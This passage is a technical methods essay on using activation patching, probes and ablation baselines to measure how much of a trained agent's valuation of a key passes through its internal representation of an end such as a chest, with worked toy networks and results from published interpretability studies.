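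Robots output continuous movements, for which *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a normalised trajectory shift. Let τₒ be the robot's original trajectory, τᵣ the trajectory when the instruction names the other of two objects, and τₚ the trajectory after a patch. The shift is

E = (τₚ − τₒ)·(τᵣ − τₒ) / ‖τᵣ − τₒ‖²

which is the fraction of the way from the original trajectory to the other one that the patch moves the robot. If the other object lies 20 cm to the right and the patch moves the hand 10 cm to the right and 5 cm up, E is 0.5, because movement at right angles to the reference direction does not count. In one of the models, MolmoBot, patching a single one of the 36 connections between the part that sees and reads and the part that moves gave an E of over 0.5. E has the convenience of already being a share of a total effect. But it measures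 where the hand goes, and a robot that barely prefers the apple may reach for it as directly as one that strongly prefers it.

Xu and colleagues looked for something like a critic inside language models. They trained a small probe on the activations of one layer to predict, as the model worked on a problem, whether its final answer would be correct. The probe did about as well when limited to less than 1% of the neurons, which they call value neurons. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, they set the top 1% of these neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, whereas zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. They also tested factual recall in one of the layers, where it hardly changed.

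The drop in accuracy is striking, but the neurons predict success only modestly well. About 67% of the time, they rank a problem the model will solve above one it will fail, before it begins its answer. Chance would give 50%, and question length alone gives 62%. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing such neurons could ruin a long calculation regardless of what they encode.

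Even if the neurons encode the chance of success, they would make a poor readout for this purpose. The probe learned to predict correct answers, so a key would raise its output by making success more likely, and the output would omit any value the model places on the key for its own sake. The neurons are a more natural candidate for the represented end.

### Fix the scale in advance

The researcher can change the scale of a readout, for example by converting logits to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Near certainty, even a large increase in the logit hardly changes the probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in the logit.

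The choice of measure affects results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patches in GPT-2 XL on factual questions. For the same patches, the ratio for the relative importance of the last token of the question's subject was 4.33 when measured in probability and 1.22 when measured in logit difference.

The problem is worse for a mediation analysis, because rescaling also creates and removes interaction. The table shows the additive network's four readouts on two other scales. The first is symlog, which replaces x with sign(x) ln(|x| + 1). The second treats each readout as the difference between two action scores and converts it to the probability of choosing the first action over the second.

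| Scale | No key | Key | Key, with m as if there were none | No key, with m as if there were one | INT | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 20% |
| Symlog | 0.69 | 2.48 | 1.39 | 2.30 | −0.51 | 39% |
| Probability | 0.731 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 1.000 | −0.22 | 82% |

The network is the same in every row. On the probability scale, the key looks almost entirely terminal because the first 2 points of the readout bring the probability most of the way to 100%.

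Psychologists have discussed this problem at least since Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised it for experiments that measure the probability of a response. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an example from him. On a 100 km trip, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when starting from 40 km/h but only about 14 when starting from 60 km/h. They explain that a suitable rescaling can remove any interaction except one that crosses over, as when a key raises the readout with a chest present and lowers it without one. An order-preserving rescaling also can't turn a positive direct effect into zero or a negative one. So if a key has some direct value on one such scale, it has some on all of them, but whether that value is 20% of the total depends on the scale.

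Reward is the natural unit for a critic's values, but some critics output compressed numbers. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) proposed symlog to handle rewards of very different sizes, and *Horizon Imagination* (2026) trains its critic to output the symlog of the expected return. One has to undo the compression before subtracting values.

For actions, Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference. Transformers, the usual kind of language model, add together the outputs of their components, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to this difference but not to a probability. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the network tends to make all its options equally likely, which moves the logit difference towards zero. In a key maze, that would look the same as the key losing its value once the chest is gone. One should therefore also check the individual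 action scores and whether the patched agent can still find its way around.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and comparing them. This is sensible if the researcher names the main measure beforehand. Otherwise, the researcher could pick the main result afterwards from figures that range from 20% to 82% for the same four runs.

### A matched pair for a key maze

Whatever differs between the two situations counts as part of the key's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with the same prompt about the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark, and comparing it with an Italian translation shows where it processes the language. The two situations used to measure the key's effect should therefore differ only in whether the key can be reached.

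The two situations can share a layout with two side rooms at equal distances from the agent, one open and one sealed, and a locked chest down the corridor. The key is in the open room in one situation and in the sealed room in the other, so both have the same walls, one key and one chest. This is better than deleting the key, which removes an object from the picture, or walling it off, which changes the layout. The chest must be in both situations so that the represented end changes only because of the key. The agent must also be equally far from the chest in both, because critics discount later reward. At 1% per step, a chest ten steps farther away is worth about 10% less.

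The action readout is the score for stepping towards the open room minus the score for stepping towards the chest. Since the open room is there in both situations, a general tendency to enter open rooms cancels out.

The key's position still differs, so one should repeat the comparison in mirror image and average the two results. A control pair also helps: moving the key between two equally distant spots in the open room should have almost no effect. The robot study used related comparisons to separate an object's identity from its location. It took all its situations from the first moment of an episode, when both objects were in view and the robot was always in the same state, which is good practice for mazes too. If sealed rooms never occurred in training, the agent may treat the sealed key as reachable, and a further version with bare floor in place of the key would reveal this.

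The set should include pairs in which the key is useless, for instance the same two mazes without the chest. In the additive network, the readouts with a chest are 1 and 11. Without one, if the network registers the chest's absence, m is 0 in both situations and the readouts are 0 and 2. Their difference of 2 equals the controlled direct effect at m = 0, so patching the end to "absent" should give the same difference. If it doesn't, either the patch did something other than set the end to "absent", or the network still represents a chest in the mazes without one.

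### A matched pair for a text agent

The same design works in the text grids that Arghal and colleagues used, where # marks a wall, A the agent, K a key, D a locked door and G the goal. The end in these grids is to reach G.

```
Key reachable        Key not reachable

# # # # # # #        # # # # # # #
# # # G # # #        # # # G # # #
# # # D # # #        # # # D # # #
# K _ A # _ #        # _ _ A # K #
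# # # # # # #        # # # # # # #
```

The two grids differ in only two characters, and the key is two columns from the agent in both. The instructions are identical. The readout is the score for LEFT minus the score for UP. Replacing D with an open square in both grids makes the key useless, because the agent can walk straight to the goal. This corresponds to fixing the end as attained, whereas removing the chest fixes it as absent.

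If the model reasons before moving, the researcher can make it answer immediately and read the scores, or let it reason and count its moves over many runs. Reading the scores gives a precise number, but for the model without its reasoning. Counting moves measures the model as people use it, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points for 100 runs when the two moves are equally common.

For both kinds of agent, the researcher should first run each pair unpatched, because any share of a small total effect is unreliable. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in their patching experiments, and before patching they kept only pairs in which the two situations had no optimal move in common and the model chose an optimal move in both. A similar filter for keys would keep the pairs in which making the key reachable clearly raises the readout. The shares would then apply only to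 situations in which the key matters to the agent, so the researcher should report how many pairs the filter removed.

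## Find and test the internal representation of the end

In the toy networks, the represented end has its own symbol in the formula, and the researcher can simply set it. A trained network has thousands or millions of activations without labels. The researcher has to find the ones that stand for the chest, and then show that they do what they appear to do. The search has four steps:

1. Propose a candidate, meaning a definite set of activations that might carry the chest's worth or its chance of being opened.
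2. Train a probe to check that the candidate contains this information.
3. Overwrite the candidate during a run and record what the agent does.
4. Accept the candidate only if changing it sends the agent after a different end and leaves its skill intact.

The last step is strict because an edit that merely stops the agent from going to the chest may have ruined the agent's ability to see or steer. If the agent walks competently to somewhere else, it has kept those abilities, so the edit has probably changed what it is heading for.

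A candidate for the representation of the end can be a single channel, a direction or a subspace. Agents that see a maze as an image usually process it through layers of channels, each of which is a small map with one activation for every patch of the maze. A direction is a weighted sum of many activations, and a subspace is several directions together. Some agents also have a separate input for the end.

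### The easiest case: an end with its own input

A goal-conditioned agent receives its current situation and, separately, the goal it should reach. A researcher therefore doesn't need to search for where the goal enters, and can redirect a well-trained agent just by giving it another goal.

However, the goal input may contain less than one would expect. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares agents trained with three different codes for the same goals. One code listed the exact path lengths to the goal from 256 landmarks, one was a learned approximation of such distances, and one was a list of random numbers that only identified the goal. In a large maze for a simulated walking robot, the agents succeeded in 30.0%, 32.2% and 31.9% of attempts, respectively. The task did leave room for improvement,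 since attaching a random code to the agent's own position more than doubled its success. Sakib and colleagues conclude that these agents use the goal input for little more than identifying the goal. If the network estimates how attainable the goal is, it must do so further along, where it combines the goal with the situation.

The input that stands for "open the chest" is the same whether or not a key is reachable. It is therefore a moderator, like the worth w in the earlier example, and the direct share measured there is 100% for every such agent. The residual share is a more informative effect. To measure it, one could change the goal to reaching a corner, for which keys are useless, and see how much of the key's value remains. The agent would still have an end, though a different one.

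### A probe shows information, not use

Most agents have no separate goal input, so the search usually begins with probes. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of activations to predict something, such as whether the chest can be opened. The researcher fits the weights on some runs and measures the probe's accuracy on others.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose critics A, B and C from the first toy case all contain both E (the chest is attainable) and K (the agent holds a key). A probe can read E perfectly in all three, although critic B does not use E.

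A probe can also find the wrong direction. E and K always agree in the training mazes, so a probe fitted on those mazes can't distinguish them. The usual fitting methods penalise large weights, so the probe would weight the two equally. If we then patch critic C along this direction, using values from the run without the key, both E and K drop to 0 and so does the output. Critic C would appear to value the key purely for the sake of the chest, although its degree of terminality is 0.4. To avoid this, we should fit the probe on mazes in which keys and chests vary independently, including mazes with a key but no chest and mazes with a chest that opens without a key.

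Finally, the probe may be computing the answer itself instead of reading one the network has computed. If the answer is obvious from the observation, a probe will be accurate on almost any activations that preserve the observation. The standard check is to train a second probe on the raw observation and compare the two probes' accuracy.

*Searching for Goals* shows why the check is needed. It studied a transformer with about 5 million weights that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals and subgoals with high accuracy, but probes on the raw observation did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next step clear. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations also did not make the agent pursue other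 goals.

*Searching for Goals* infers from the probes that the agent does not appear to represent goals explicitly. This goes slightly too far, because an agent can use a variable that is also easy to see on the screen, as a chest usually is, and the two probes would then perform equally well. The failed interventions are better evidence, although they rule out only one way of editing the activations.

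### Redirecting a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) were the first to find and edit the representation of an end in a sizeable trained agent, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead.

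A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues used plots to pick out 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the values of these channels with values from other mazes and looked at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the top right split. In 200 mazes, the most likely action there changed 40% of the time when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The second figure is a useful control because it shows that the channels carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

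The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to +5.5. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. They scored the edits by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to the chosen square. In small mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese outside these channels.

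This is a partial success on the fourth step, but the edits changed where the network represented the cheese, whereas measuring a key's value requires making the network represent the chest as unattainable or worthless. Another experiment in the same study comes closer to this. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference in activations from the activations in later runs. In 100 mazes this substantially reduced the probability of heading for the cheese, and the network often behaved as if the cheese were absent. Adding the difference did not increase the probability. An edit that works in one direction may therefore fail in the other, so one should test a candidate in the direction the measurement will use.

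The thesis on the key-and-gem game Heist followed up this work with a study of how an agent chooses between several targets. It found that the same channels responded to all the keys and to the gem, at different levels of activation, and it found none reserved for one kind of object. A probe on one layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy, but most of the single-channel edits that redirected the agent needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

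The cleanest intervention in that agent was to set a region's activations to zero, as described above, which kept the agent out. This worked whichever object was there, so these activations seem to mark places as worth visiting, which makes them a poor choice for the representation of the end. If a key lay in the same region as the gem, zeroing the region would remove the key's own attraction along with the gem's, and the key would wrongly look instrumental.

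### Plans and reflexes are not ends

The best-controlled interventions on an agent of this kind come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto target squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decode, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. These probes far outperformed probes on the raw observation, and the decoded directions usually formed connected routes.

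Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they did the same with random vectors of similar size. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so merely damaging the agent would not count.

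| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, so the 56.2% is much less impressive than it looks by itself. The other results are strong evidence that the network uses these representations.

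However, the edits changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. Using a represented plan as the represented end would be a mistake, because a plan for opening a chest includes fetching the key. Erasing the plan would erase the agent's interest in the key, whether or not the agent also wanted the key for its own sake.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read such plans directly from individual channels in a network of the same design. They classed 59 of its 96 channels as holding routes. Clearing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 route channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

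They also measured how often editing each group of channels could make the agent take a different move that they had chosen. The edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for the channels that hold the boxes' routes and 99.7% for a group that only passes the next move to the output. Activations close to the output naturally do best on this test, although they are the furthest from representing any end. An edit that changes the agent's next action is therefore not enough evidence that a candidate represents the end.

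A more promising group is the eight channels that mainly mark where the targets are. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network builds its routes partly by working backwards from the targets. A natural test would be to move one of these marks to an ordinary square and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

The Craftax agent, by contrast, may have no represented end to find. After the probes failed, *Searching for Goals* trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows. It then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task.

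*Searching for Goals* calls this result inconclusive as evidence about goals. The transplanted weights might evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, or they might strengthen a reflex, such as approaching coal when coal is in view. Overall, the paper favours the reflex explanation. Either way, the weights can't be the mediator, because they are the same in the runs with and without the key. Retraining also gives the agent a new pursuit, so it doesn't show how the agent represented its old ones.

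### How a patch can work by waking a dormant pathway

Patching along a direction carries a risk of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output exactly as the researcher hoped, even though the network does not ordinarily use that direction. They demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. If we label the units with keys and chests and multiply the output by ten, it becomes a version of critic B:

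- h₁ is 1 when the chest is attainable, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- h₂ is 0 in every ordinary run, although the output would respond if it changed.
- h₃ is 1 when the agent has the key.

The output is 10(2h₂ + h₃), so this network values the key only for its own sake. As before, the chest is attainable in training exactly when the agent has the key.

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 with the key and 0 without it. To reduce the sum to 0 while changing nothing else, the patch subtracts one half from each unit.

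| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Key, with h₁ patched | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Key, with the direction patched | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Patching h₁ alone has no effect, which is the correct result. Patching the direction pushes h₂ to −0.5, a value it never takes without patching, and this cancels the key's contribution. The sum h₁ + h₂ also predicts perfectly whether the chest is attainable, so a probe would support the researcher's choice. The researcher would conclude that all of the key's value depends on the chest, when none of it does.

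Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention Mary and John and break off just before naming the person John gave something to, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model passes along the position of the repeated name, and had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that block for a direction, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the intended effect on the output. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running total to which each component adds its output.

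The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model, on average, preferred the wrong name.

| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

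In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot affect anything downstream is removed, and patching the entire block slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues also found such a direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so it is very unlikely that the direction reflects something the block had learned.

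### The reply, and which controls to use

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how the network responds to interventions. Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation, and that the block could contain two signals that normally cancel out. The dispute over the word matters little for measuring a key's value, because the aim is to find how much of that value passes through the represented end in ordinary runs, and a pathway that is inactive in those runs carries none of it.

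One of Wu and colleagues' more specific objections is that the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for their own direction in the residual stream. They point out that if a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5%, a patch could halve its preference for that name without changing any answers. This is a good reason not to claim to have found the main carrier of a signal. But a degree of terminality comes from a graded readout, so a spurious effect of 46.7% would badly distort it.

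Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. They argue that such a direction will fit that pair and probably no other, and that one should train on many examples and test on different ones. Wu and colleagues are right, but this objection does not affect the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

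Their most technical objection is that the control in the second row of the table would also reject correct directions. They calculate that in the three-unit network the correct unit, h₃, keeps only 20% of its effect after one removes the part of the direction that the output ignores. This is because the removal also shortens the direction. If one restores the original length before patching, h₃ keeps its full effect, but so does the spurious direction, because a network with a single output has only one direction left after the removal. So the control fails in this toy network with or without the restored length. It may work better in GPT-2, where the block writes to 768 dimensions and more directions remain.

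Patching the whole layer does not expose the problem in the toy network either, because h₃ is in the same layer, but checking the value of h₂ does. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that a dormant direction by definition does not vary across ordinary inputs, so any patch that moves it takes the network outside its normal range. The paper also shows that hidden pathways can produce behaviour that seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. A third control should therefore check whether each patched activation still has an ordinary value.

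The simplest precaution is to look in the residual stream or another bottleneck, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because no signal can then bypass the patch. One should also never choose a direction by how much patching it lowers the key's value, since that is the quantity to be measured, and an optimiser set to lower it will find some way to do so. It is better to find the direction from differences between chests in mazes without keys, and only then apply it to the key.

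### Tests for a key and a chest

In the running example, the acceptance tests can use a maze with two chests that the agent can open, one near and one far. Lowering the candidate representation for the near chest should send the agent to the far one. If the edit leaves the agent's skill intact, the agent should take about as many steps as an unedited agent in the same maze without the near chest. If it wanders or stands still, the edit has done something other than devalue the chest. Edits of the same size in random directions show how often an edit succeeds by chance, and patches from mazes with the same chests in a different layout show how much other information the candidate carries.

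Redirection alone does not show that the candidate is free of the key. Two further mazes help with this:

- In a maze with a key and no chest, a representation of the chest's attainability should stay low.
- In a maze with a chest that opens without a key, it should be high.

An activation that tracks keys would do the reverse in both. If the candidate is high in both mazes, the network may be wrongly predicting a chest wherever it detects a key, which would be an important finding about the agent rather than a fault in the candidate. The second maze may be unfamiliar to the agent, so one should first check that the agent walks to the chest.

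These tests have no established pass mark, so the researcher should set one before looking at the key's value and run the tests on mazes not used to find the candidate. Even a candidate that passes may be only one of several places where the network represents the end.

### When no candidate passes

If the search fails, the formulas will still produce a number, but it will be misleading. Critic A, for example, values the key only for the sake of the chest. If we patch an activation that has no influence on its output, such as one that tracks the colour of the walls, the output with the key stays at 10, so the direct share and the residual share are both 100%. We would get the same shares for critics B and C, or any other network, so they don't show how a network values the key.

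Without an accepted representation of the end, the degree of terminality is therefore undefined, not 100%. The network may represent the chest in a form that the search missed, such as one that no linear probe can read, and a failed search rarely shows that there was nothing to find. Or the network may represent no end at all and approach keys by reflex, as the Craftax agent perhaps approaches coal. Assigning 100% to a network of reflexes because none of the key's value depends on a represented end would equate an agent that approaches keys out of habit with one that values them for their own sake.

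If the search finds no represented end, the researcher should report that and list the layers, kinds of candidate and tests it covered. The researcher can still report how much the readout for the key falls when the maze has no chest. That drop shows how the agent responds to its surroundings, but it is not a degree of terminality, because the agent may not have registered that the chest is gone.

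## Choose the baseline that stands for the end's absence

Once the researcher has found the represented end, they replace it in the patched run with another value, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. In the additive network, whose readout is 2k + 10m, the key keeps between 10% and 100% of its total effect, depending on which of the usual baselines the researcher chooses.

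### Four standard replacements

Overwriting an activation to remove what it contributes is called ablation. Interpretability researchers mostly use one of four values:

- zero
- the activation's mean over a dataset of situations
- its value in a situation drawn at random from that dataset (resampling)
- its value in a matched run, on a situation that differs only in the feature under study

In the additive network, adding the key raises m from 0.1 to 0.9 and the readout from 1 to 11. Suppose the key is reachable in half of the dataset's mazes, so the mean of m is 0.5. We run the network with the key and overwrite m. To find the share of the effect that remains, we subtract the no-key readout of 1 from the new readout and divide by the total effect of 10.

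| Replacement for m | Readout | Fall from 11 | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched run without the key (0.1) | 3 | 8 | 20% |
| Zero | 2 | 9 | 10% |
| Mean (0.5) | 7 | 4 | 60% |
| Random draw (0.1 or 0.9) | 3 or 11 | 8 or 0 | 20% or 100% |

Only the matched value reliably gives the direct share of 20%. Zero gives too small a share because, even without the key, the network represents a 10% chance of opening the chest, which adds 1 point to that run's readout. Setting m to zero removes this point from the run with the key but not from the run without it, so the comparison understates the key's direct effect by 1 point.

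*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a general version of this. In a model whose parts add up, patching a part moves the readout in proportion to how much the part differs between the two runs (here 10 × 0.8 = 8), while deleting it moves the readout in proportion to its full level (here 10 × 0.9 = 9). Neither effect limits the size of the other.

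A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), compared patching and deletion in a pretrained model. Their effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852 across the five cases, where a patching effect of 1 means that the patch fully restores the original output. Part of that gap may instead come from the patches and deletions having started from different inputs.

Using the mean as the baseline causes the opposite error. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average. The mean baseline removes only the deviation, whereas zero removes both parts. In the toy network, the mean leaves a 50% chance of opening the chest, five times the chance without a key, so half of the key's instrumental value remains and looks terminal. The result also depends on the dataset. If the key were reachable in 90% of the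 mazes, the mean would be 0.82 and the key would keep 92% of its total effect.

A baseline of zero doesn't depend on a dataset, but what it represents depends on how the network encodes the end. Suppose a second network stores n = m − 0.9 and computes 2k + 10n + 9. Its output always matches the first network's. But n is already 0 in the run with the key, so setting it to zero changes nothing, and the key appears to keep 100% of its value. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

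### Fix the end at the same value in both runs

All of these errors come from overwriting m in one run and leaving it alone in the other. The remedy is to fix m at the same value in both:

| Value of m in both runs | Readout with the key | Readout without the key | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 20% |

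The difference is the controlled direct effect. The second network gives the same answer, since its readouts are 11 and 9 with n at 0 in both runs. A researcher who uses random draws has to use each draw in both runs.

The share is 20% at every fixed value of the end only because the network is additive. When the key and the end interact, the share depends on the value chosen, so the chosen value has to represent a real absence of the end.

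In the gating network, V = k(2 + 8g), the chest's represented worth g is 1 in every ordinary run, so the mean, a random draw and the run without the key all set g to 1. These baselines leave the key with 100% of its value, although its residual share is 20%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a similar case in a tiny transformer whose program was known exactly because a compiler had written its weights. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. Swapping in the connection's values from another text therefore has no effect, while setting those values to zero destroys information that the program needs. Whether the connection counts as part of the mechanism thus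 depends on the replacement. Likewise, if every maze in the dataset contains a valuable chest, averaging or resampling cannot remove the chest's value.

### Four meanings of absence

The end could be absent because there is no chest, because the chest is worthless, because the agent can't reach it, or because the agent is pursuing something else. A researcher needs a different source run for each case.

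| The end is | Where the replacement can come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The same maze without the chest | Training may have included no such maze |
| Worthless | The same maze with a kind of chest that never gave reward | Most environments have only one kind of chest |
| Unreachable | The same maze with the chest walled in | The network may not register the wall |
| Replaced | The same maze with another goal | The key may be useful for the new goal too |

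In the network V = 2k + pw, the first three baselines are equivalent because each sets the probability p or the worth w (normally 10) to zero.

They can still differ in practice, because the source run has to change the activation that the researcher overwrites. If the activation represents only the chest's worth, walling in the chest leaves it at its usual value of 10, so the patch does nothing and the key's value looks entirely terminal. Changing that activation requires a worthless or missing chest, while changing one that represents the chance of success requires an unreachable or missing chest.

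Replacing the end can give a very different number. Suppose the new end is to open a door worth 6 points that needs the same key. The chance of success still rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when the key is reachable, so the key adds 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 points, or 68% of the original total. If the new end is instead to reach an open corner, the key does not affect the chance of success and adds only 2 points. The 68% correctly describes how much of the key's value remains after the change of goal, but most of that remaining value is still instrumental.

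Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching shows only the effect of what differs between the two runs. Swapping one chest for another would therefore miss whatever makes chests in general worth a key.

Substituting a different end can also do more than remove the old one. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that incorrect content in a language model's component was substantially more disruptive than no content, although the same component behaved differently on another task. If the readout falls after the end is changed, the new end may have caused some of the fall.

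An open chest is an ambiguous baseline, though it is easy to arrange. The network might represent the end as attained, which corresponds to the guarantee in Ward and colleagues' test of intention, or the chest as used up, which for a critic amounts to the end's absence because an open chest gives no further reward.

For the degree of terminality, a missing chest is usually the best baseline. It makes the key useless, it lowers both the chance of success and the worth, and the mazes are easy to build. A worthless chest would suit the question equally well if the environment had one. For goal-conditioned agents, it is simpler to switch to a goal that needs no key.

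### How far the choice has changed published results

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the replacement value and the reference set implicit. Experiments on language models show how much this omission can hide. Most of these experiments test circuits, small sets of components that supposedly perform a task. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

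The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences about Mary and John with the right name. Its discoverers used mean ablation and found that 87% of the preference for that name survived. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable methods, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The baseline did not account for all of this variation, since they also changed which connections and word positions they ablated. But replacing the mean with resampled values lowered the score systematically, and computing the mean over more sentences raised it.

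Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured the damage from ablating single components of the same model on the same task. Their own method replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as a resampled value, 33.0% as much as the mean and 88.9% as much as a matched value. Replacing the output with zero therefore made the median component look about nine times as important as replacing it with the optimal constant did.

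Li and Janson explain the excess by distinguishing deletion, the loss of information about the actual input, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state it never reached in training. The optimal constant also contains no information about the input, so the extra damage from zero, the mean or resampling must come from spoofing.

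To measure the key's value, we want the network to treat the maze as one without a chest, so the optimal constant is not the best baseline. In the additive network, with keys in half of the mazes, the constant that minimises the squared error in the readout is 0.5, the same as the mean. This constant represents having no information about the chest, and the key still has value in that case. Li and Janson count all spoofing as an error because they want to know how well a model could do without a component. For our purpose, spoofing the absence of a chest is useful, and the spoofing to avoid is the kind that puts the network in an incoherent state.

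There is fairly good evidence that random noise damages the mechanism that uses the information, as well as removing the information itself. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared adding noise to the key words of a prompt with replacing them by similar words. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the largest patching effects were two to five times higher with noise. On sentences like those about Mary and John, the attention heads that copy the answer normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. A matched replacement preserved this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, but noise left 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the components that steer these heads recovered the model's whole preference after a matched replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

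The choice of baseline can also change results in newer models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. On a task about comparing years, they changed the baseline from a mean to a value from a contrasting prompt, and the new circuit had an overlap of 0.571 with the original. When they also combined scores across prompts with a median instead of a sum, the overlap fell to 0.086. All three circuits matched the model's answers about equally well. The baseline does not always matter much, since changing it alone on a grammar task gave an overlap of 0.960. These searches used a fast approximation to patching, which adds noise.

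### Why unnatural activations mislead

Fixing the end at the same value in both runs does not help if the value is one that the network never produces. Suppose that every training maze had a chest, so that m never fell below 0.1, and that the network computes

V = 2k + 10m + 40k × max(0, 0.05 − m).

The last term is zero whenever m is at least 0.05, so in ordinary runs this network behaves like the additive one. But if we set m to 0 in both runs, the readouts are 4 and 0, and the share is 40% instead of 20%. The last term was never active in training, so training did nothing to remove it.

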